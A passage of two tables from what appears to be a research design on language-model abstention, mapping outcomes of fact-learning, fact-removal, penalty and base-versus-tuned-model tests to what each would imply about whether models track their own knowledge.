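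| Learning one fact about a person ends abstention on that fact but not on others | Abstention tracks the fact, and familiarity with the name isn't enough to explain it |
| Removing a fact leads to made-up answers in a model that usually declines what it doesn't know | Its abstention doesn't respond to this kind of loss, or the removal also damaged the signal |
| The switching point follows the stated penalty | The model uses a graded estimate of its chance of being right |
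| The tuned model passes the two-model and single-fact tests, and the base model also passes them under varied examples | Post-training probably elicited an ability from pretraining |
| The tuned model passes those tests and the base model fails them | Post-training may have created the ability, or the prompts may have failed to bring it out in the base model |
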